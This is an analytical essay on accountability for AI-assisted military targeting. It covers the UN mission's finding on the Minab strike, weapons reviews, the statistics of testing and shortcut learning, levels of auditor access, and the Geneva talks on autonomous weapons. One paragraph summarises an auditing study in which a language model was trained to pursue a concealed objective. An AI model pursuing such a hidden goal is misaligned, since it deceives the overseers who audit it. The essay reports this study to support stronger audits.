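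Bo also warns that a black box may make it impossible to test causation. That is too pessimistic if investigators can run counterfactual tests on the recorded frame, but realistic for a drone that destroyed its only record. In either case, criminal causation also concerns human acts. If the operator would have attacked on an informant's tip even without the alert, knowing why the system raised it would not explain the strike.

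Proving a state's responsibility is generally easier, because investigators don't have to identify a guilty individual. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it, which includes the acts of its armed forces, breaches one of its obligations. Whether a breach requires particular knowledge or intent depends on the obligation, so a failure to take feasible precautions can be enough even if no single officer committed a crime. The state could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming the software, since its own people chose and activated it.

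The Vincennes case shows that victims' families can be compensated without an explanation of the error. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability, although nobody had settled why four sailors reported that a climbing aircraft was descending.

Just Security argues that states should pay more attention to their own responsibility, because harm involving AI is less likely to come from one person's misconduct than from collective failures such as poor training, insufficient testing and overreliance on certain kinds of data. In any of these cases, a prosecutor might find no single officer at fault, even though the army as a whole had failed to take precautions it could have taken.

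### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The missile strike on the school in Minab shows how far an outside inquiry can get without the attacker's software. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the report's central paragraph, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), the Mission had no American answers to its requests for information and no full disclosure of the Pentagon's internal investigation.

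Press accounts of the report do not mention any access to targeting software. The Mission probably had none, since Washington did not answer its questions.

The experts' first findings concern the strike itself and do not depend on how the school became a target. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they concluded the school was the intended point of impact, and that they ruled out both a stray missile and incidental damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that they considered the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use.

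On precautions, the Mission found that the United States had not updated the information on the school in its targeting databases and had not confirmed that the building was a military objective. The Mission could not inspect those databases because it did not have American cooperation, so this finding presumably relies on published reporting and on inference from the visible changes at the site. The inference is reasonable, because officers who knew that the building was a school would either have left it alone or have attacked it deliberately, and there is no sign that they did so deliberately.

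The last step is the hardest to support. The Mission called the failure "more than mere negligence" and held that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", but only people can be aware of a risk. An analyst reportedly noted changes at the site in 2019, which may count for a good deal in deciding what the state knew or could have checked. It does not show that the officers who approved the strike in 2026 knew of the note. They might have known in general that many database entries were old, which would be some evidence of recklessness, but the published accounts don't establish that either.

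If an officer believed that the Maven platform would flag outdated intelligence, that belief is evidence that she was unaware of the risk. It may also be evidence that the armed forces trained her badly, which would strengthen the case against the state. If the platform had displayed the date of the last check and she had approved the target anyway, the case against her would be much stronger. A recording of her screen could show whether the date was displayed, without any analysis of how the software ranked its targets.

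The choice of crime is also open to dispute. Additional Protocol I describes indiscriminate attacks chiefly as those that are not or cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Missiles aimed accurately at one building that officers took for a military site don't fit that description easily, although the failure to verify the target may still have broken the rule on precautions. The Opinio Juris article calls the Mission's analysis unconvincing in its headline. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as based on a reckless failure to verify the target, and according to the article's summary, the Mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

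Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel intentionally directed attacks against a civilian object in its air strike on Tehran's Evin prison. For Minab, the Mission alleged recklessness instead, so President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose does not rebut the allegation.

The same Minab report also covers a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd, where the experts counted 22 civilian deaths. The United States denies that its forces struck the city, so the first dispute is over whether they did. According to Rona, the Mission objects to the choice of a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. If that is right, investigators would need to identify the missile and find out what its users expected it to do, but not how any software had classified the building.

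What the officers believed at Minab is also uncertain because news reports differ. An early Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, attributes to the Mission the claim that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The fuller version in The Business Times omits this claim and refers to the outdated databases. The omission makes the claim unsafe to rely on, but if it were true, officers would have had a second reason to attack, and an inquiry would have to examine how they had checked the intelligence.

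"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction would require. The Mission is not a court and can't bring a case, but courts may use its findings. The White House and the State Department have rejected the Mission's findings.

### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in 2023 that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard people don't meet, since human decisions are opaque too. Bo sets out his related argument about accountability. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does someone who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions. Heller therefore thinks an accountability gap for autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when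 states use only human soldiers". He expects such weapons to misidentify fewer targets because they lack human biases and emotions.

Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts the comparison, because armed forces publish too little about human errors to provide a benchmark, and tests of a machine on one sample of data may not predict its accuracy in a new war. Her more fundamental objection is that most military AI works with people. Her example is Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as targets for the Israeli military. A source told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If such a check misses an error, it makes little sense to call the error purely human or purely mechanical.

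Bo also draws on research into aviation accidents. Investigators and courts continued to concentrate on pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An inquiry into the truck could make the same mistake if it blamed the operator for missing an error when the training and the pace of work had made that failure almost unavoidable. Jonathan Kwik, whom Bo cites, calls such failures "forced errors".

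Heller is right that people often can't say why they saw what they saw. Criminal courts have never had direct access to anyone's mind, so they infer intent from what people said and did and the information they had, as German prosecutors did with the colonel at Kunduz. Human opacity is therefore a good argument against the claim that no use of an opaque system could ever be lawful. But it does not excuse an army from keeping records or testing a network it can still run.

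Bill Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, objects to the comparison on more practical grounds: armed forces can identify human errors and learn from them. A supervisor who left his equipment on the wrong range can admit it, and the navy can add a check to its drills. But people may misremember or protect themselves, and investigators who have the frame and the model can replay a network's decision, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Without the frame and the model, an army may learn only that the network was wrong, which is not enough to prevent the same error from happening again.

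Fifty drones running the same model file may all make the same mistake about the same kind of truck, which fifty officers are unlikely to do because their training and habits differ. This is a stronger reason to look for the cause of a network's error than the network's opacity alone, and it would apply even if the network made fewer errors than the officers.

### Who controls the evidence?

Investigators can collect operational logs, intelligence, footage, weapon fragments, testimony, and material from local journalists and human rights groups. According to Just Security, the ICRC recommends that states "use all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence, but it is largely unsettled what that covers when a weapon relies on AI. The law of war does not list required evidence, and each state decides what is enough to bring a charge. Just Security says AI may help investigations as well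 as complicate them, since digital systems can produce logs that older weapons never did.

A state should not be able to choose a system that doesn't record evidence and thereby make that evidence infeasible to collect. Since a ground station can store the frames cheaply, investigators who find none should ask who decided not to keep them and why.

The side under suspicion holds most of this evidence. At Minab, the Pentagon has the targeting records and the interviews. At al-Qaim, even the military's own spokesperson could not say whether the strike was one of those AI had helped plan. An outside investigator can establish what the missile hit, and often what was visible there beforehand, but cannot learn the date an officer opened the target file unless the military or a court releases it.

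International courts can partly solve this problem by relying on indirect evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, mines had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice allowed a freer use of indirect evidence because Albania alone controlled the area, and it concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. A court could similarly infer that a state had not taken feasible precautions if the target was recognisable as a school, years of satellite pictures were available, and the state's failure to check them was unexplained. It would be much harder to infer what a particular officer had known.

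In the same case, Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court declined to draw conclusions against it from the refusal alone. An army that keeps its model and logs secret might therefore lose a case for failing to take precautions, even though the reason its network flagged the target remains unknown.

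## What can a legal review or an audit demand?

An army can look for faults in a targeting network before the first strike as well as after it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A government lawyer usually conducts this weapons review using test reports. A good review of the network that scored the invented gas truck at 0.91 might have found its problem with gas trucks before anyone died.

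The state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. Practice is also uneven. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate said that some other states outside the protocol also have effective procedures, while some parties have none.

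Bill Boothby, the former Royal Air Force lawyer, explains for the Lieber Institute that a reviewer has to consider only the circumstances in which the armed forces intend to use the weapon. If an army has the truck network reviewed for open desert and then wants to use it over a town, it needs further legal advice. Commanders may assume that a system issued to them is lawful within the limits stated in the review or the instructions for use. Those limits can prevent a bad strike only if the reviewer knows which conditions to rule out, and a reviewer who wrote "open country only" would not have warned anybody about dirt roads.

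Which software counts as part of a weapon is also unsettled. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that, read literally, this characterisation could include components that only might feed into such a weapon's targeting, and that Article 36 might then require states to review them. In the truck's case, the review could extend to the model that predicts rocket routes from phone data, though it is unclear whether the experts intended that.

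### Can good test results stand in for an explanation?

In June 2026 Boothby asked whether good test results are enough to accept a system when nobody knows how it turns its input into its output. He worries that such a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same reasoning with disastrous results. He doesn't settle the question, but he expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and suggests they set a required level for each use. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require absolute confidence, while other uses of force might require a high or very high level of confidence.

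One argument for relying on tests is that the law governs whom people attack and how carefully, and a network can meet a commander's needs even if no one can interpret its weights. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because patients resemble the people in earlier trials much more than one battlefield resembles another, and because enemies try to make targeting systems fail.

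The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), by West Point professor Scott Sullivan, argues that explainability should be a priority again. Sullivan says commanders can't properly judge whether a target is military, or verify it, without knowing what information the system relied on and how it weighed that information. He sees a greater problem with proportionality, because the military advantage of an attack changes over the course of the war and a commander may be unable to tell how the software valued it. He also regrets that governments have lost interest in explainability. NATO's first AI strategy made explainability and traceability a core principle, but its revised strategy set no goals for explainability.

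Sullivan's argument is strong against software that calculates whether an attack is proportionate. It is weaker against a classifier that only labels trucks, because the commander can check the label against other evidence. Part of what he wants doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because a screen can show the operator the frame, the age of the database entry and the source of each report.

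Nathan Wood argued in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, also from 2024, that explainability mainly serves the people who design and repair a system. He noted that many autonomous weapons contain no AI and that most of the others use models simple enough to explain. For the remaining, opaque systems, he thought it mattered more that operators learn to work with the system as a team than that they receive explanations. He warned that explanations could do harm by leading operators to think that an explainable system makes fewer mistakes. The *HIVE* experiment supports this concern, since explanations raised people's trust in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

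Wood and Sullivan disagree mainly about the operator, who may have four seconds to decide. A weapons reviewer has weeks and can have the developers run another test, so an explanation can be useful to the reviewer even if it doesn't replace testing.

### What a run without errors proves

Suppose testers show the truck network a series of civilian vehicles and count every alert as an error. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing a perfect result is

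p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Independent trials, no errors | Upper limit for the error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

"95% confidence" means a network with an error rate above the limit would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. One error in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

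Whether an error rate of 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how the army uses the system. If its drones score 20,000 civilian vehicles a day, that rate would produce 20 false alerts. That might be tolerable if an officer has ten minutes to examine each alert, but not if an alert directly triggers a missile strike. A reviewer could therefore approve a network for showing alerts to an officer but reject the same network for an autonomous weapon.

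The trials also have to be independent, which frames from the same video often are not. Testers who film 30 trucks and take 100 frames of each have 3,000 pictures, but successive frames show the same truck on the same road. If the network handles one frame correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too. The test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would put the limit near 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1. A reviewer should ask how many different vehicles, places and days the test covered, as well as how many pictures.

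### How a shortcut passes the test

The limit holds only for vehicles like those in the test. Suppose every launcher in the test stood on a dirt road and every civilian truck on asphalt. A network that recognised launch tubes and a network that recognised dirt roads would then both get a perfect result:

| Test vehicle | Network that recognises tubes | Network that recognises dirt roads |
|---|---|---|
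| Launcher on dirt | Alert | Alert |
| Civilian truck on asphalt | No alert | No alert |
| Civilian truck on dirt | No alert | False alert |
| Launcher on asphalt | Alert | Missed |

If the test contained only the first two kinds of vehicle, 3,000 trials would reveal no more about the shortcut than 30. For the same reason, the radar networks that identified vehicles partly from the surrounding grass passed their standard tests.

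A shortcut can also go undetected in a test that includes a few pictures that could expose it. Suppose 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the test are on dirt roads, and the network raises a false alert for 40 per cent of those and for none of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.4 per cent, so it has a 30 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without an error (0.996³⁰⁰). If the army then uses it in a region where half of the civilian vehicles are on dirt roads, it will raise a false alert for 20 per cent of civilian vehicles there, although the test seemed to show a rate below 1 per cent.

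A test with ten civilian vehicles, all on dirt roads, would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because the chance that this network would classify all ten correctly is 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰). But to choose those vehicles, someone would first have to suspect that the type of road affects the classification.

An explanation can suggest what to test. If attribution maps of correctly identified launchers keep highlighting the road, testers can photograph civilian trucks on dirt roads and check whether the system labels them as launchers. The map doesn't have to be right, because the new photographs test the suspicion directly, and a misleading map wastes only a day of photography. Explanation methods often fail in experiments where researchers know the true cause, but that matters much less when the maps are used only to suggest tests. But a map that highlights only the launcher's tubes is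 no reason to skip the road test, because the maps in those experiments often missed shortcuts that covered the whole background.

Boothby wants testers to list every factor that can make an AI system perform badly, and to test for all of them. Nobody can draw up a complete list for an image network, because it can learn from anything that differs between the classes in its training images. A reviewer can still ask for the testers' list and for an account of how they looked for factors that weren't on it.

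### When the model changes after the review

A perfect result in 3,000 trials applies only to the version of the network that was tested. If the developers retrain it every month, the version that flags a truck in June may never have passed the test that the January version passed. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, called for states to review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The British delegate proposed "material" instead, a more familiar term in legal reviews, and the group's chair used it in a later draft.

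Neither word helps much with a neural network, because developers often can't tell whether a change is material until they have tested the new version. A change that sounds trivial may matter. Rane's 8-bit conversions, for example, altered a few decisions in every hundred. Accuracy hardly changed, so a lawyer who saw only the accuracy figures would probably have called the conversions immaterial.

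A practical rule would be to run every new file, including a converted one, on the stored test pictures and list each decision that differs from the approved version's. With 3,000 pictures, this takes well under two minutes even at the slower detector speed reported for D-RISE. If 3 per cent of the decisions differ, somebody has to check 90 pictures, which is an afternoon's work. The reviewer could decide in advance how many new false alerts would require another legal review. The testers also need some fresh pictures each time, because developers who keep adjusting a network until it passes the same test will eventually fit it to that test's pictures.

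US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (January 2023 version) requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, to make sure that the change hasn't impaired important safety features. But the testing covers the new version, and the directive can't guarantee that it includes civilian trucks on dirt roads.

### What auditors can check with each kind of access

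An auditor from outside the developer's team depends on what the army or the company lets them use. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published in 2024, that auditors who can only send queries will miss faults that they could find with the weights, the training data or the developers' documents. For the truck network, the differences would look like this:

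| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Replay, error rates on the auditor's own pictures, counterfactual tests | How the network came to depend on the road; faults nobody thought to test |
| Queries and weights | All of the above, plus gradients, the effect of switching features off, and how the network responds to further training | Which pictures the developers trained it on |
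| Queries, weights, training data and records | All of the above, plus the roads in the training pictures, earlier false alerts and failed tests | Whatever the developers did not record |

An auditor can use queries alone to establish whether this truck would have triggered the alert on asphalt, as long as a hash deposited before the strike proves that the queried file is the one the drone carried.

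Access to the weights mostly helps the auditor search faster. A single gradient calculation gives the effect of slightly changing each value in the frame. An auditor limited to queries would need more than a million runs to test the values one at a time, which would take nearly five hours at the faster D-RISE speed. The auditor can use the time saved to look for small changes that make the network flag an ordinary truck, and so learn how fragile the network is.

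Access to the training data may be the most useful addition, and an auditor could use it without understanding neural networks. The auditor could sort the training pictures by vehicle and road surface in a spreadsheet. If 4,800 of 5,000 launchers stood on dirt and only 60 of 20,000 civilian trucks did, the auditor would know to test first whether the system relies on dirt to identify launchers. The auditor could also compare the training and test pictures to see whether both sets came from the same field on the same morning.

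Records of failed tests also matter because developers can test many networks and submit only one that passes. A network with an error rate of 1 per cent has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. If developers try 20 such networks, each on 300 new vehicles, the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. A reviewer who sees only that network's report will conclude that its error rate is probably below 1 per cent, when it is 1 per cent. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of every version the developers tested.

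Some experimental evidence supports wider access, though it does not come from weapons. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to tell how much each kind of access contributed, and a concealed aim in a language model is quite different from a classifier's reliance on roads.

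Secrecy makes inspection harder but not impossible. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors run their own analyses on a model without being able to copy it, for example at a secure site or through a restricted connection. Armies already let cleared contractors work with secret equipment, and an army that lets a contractor retrain its network can hardly claim that no inspector could examine it safely.

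### What American policy promises

Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous weapons to follow the ethical principles that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Under the "Traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". In November 2023, the United States and other countries adopted almost the same wording in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. As Sullivan quotes the declaration, states should develop military AI with "methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent and auditable".

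Sullivan objects that this covers only what goes into making the model, not the model itself, and that the declaration never mentions explainability. Someone relying on its wording could ask where the launcher pictures came from but might have no basis for asking why one truck scored 0.91. Despite this gap, the promise would be very useful if armies kept it, because training data and design documents are what auditors with query access most often lack.

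The principle doesn't specify who may audit. "Relevant personnel" most naturally means people inside the department or its contractors, such as the testers and the reviewing lawyer. The principle gives no access to a foreign court, a UN inquiry or the truck driver's family.

### How explainability dropped out of the Geneva text

For more than a decade, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for legal reviews, weapons tests in realistic simulations and effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. It did not mention traceability or explainability, and it listed reviews and testing as measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. In March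 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for the phrase about legal obligations to be deleted, because the campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument.

By July the draft was stricter. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph imposing "requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" on how these weapons operate. The ICRC read that paragraph together with a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. This makes sense because people who don't know what makes a network flag a truck will find it hard to anticipate which trucks it will flag in a new place.

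The ICRC also wanted to restore an earlier provision that limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians in the afternoon. The restriction would also make testing more meaningful. Testers can use labelled pictures to measure how reliably a network recognises a tank, but a picture of a bus may not show who is using it.

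At the experts' last meeting, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates agreed far more on the value of predictability than on how much of it to require. Australia and Singapore wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately", and Singapore noted that other delegations were still asking what standard would apply. A standard could specify a maximum error rate, a confidence level and a list of conditions, but none of the delegates quoted in the transcript proposed one.

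The British delegate gave the most precise definition of "traceable". In technical usage, she said, it means the ability to "track and reconstruct the lifecycle, data lineage, and decision logic" behind a system's outputs. She considered this so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability alone. That would have been a mistake, because armies can already meet a demand for traceability but may not be able to meet one for explainability. An army can make a decision largely traceable by keeping the model file, the frame and the training data, even if nobody can explain why the network reached it.

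But on the Thursday, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed terms of the law of war, and he presented an amended version. In another United Nations transcript, Chile's delegate then regretted that explainability no longer ranked with "predictable, reliable and traceable". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts adopted a report by consensus the next day that contained none of these four terms. The adopted report also no longer referred to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, but does not say which of them opposed which word.

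The CCW's review conference ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations.

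Løvold (2026) is harsher in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By his account, a majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia then refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold blames both countries in his headline, although he describes only Russia refusing wording on the last night. He advises states that want binding rules to pursue them elsewhere.

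The experts could restore traceability to the text during the next two years, but any party can block the change. For now, the convention gives an outside auditor no right to see a network, its test results or the frame it received before a strike.
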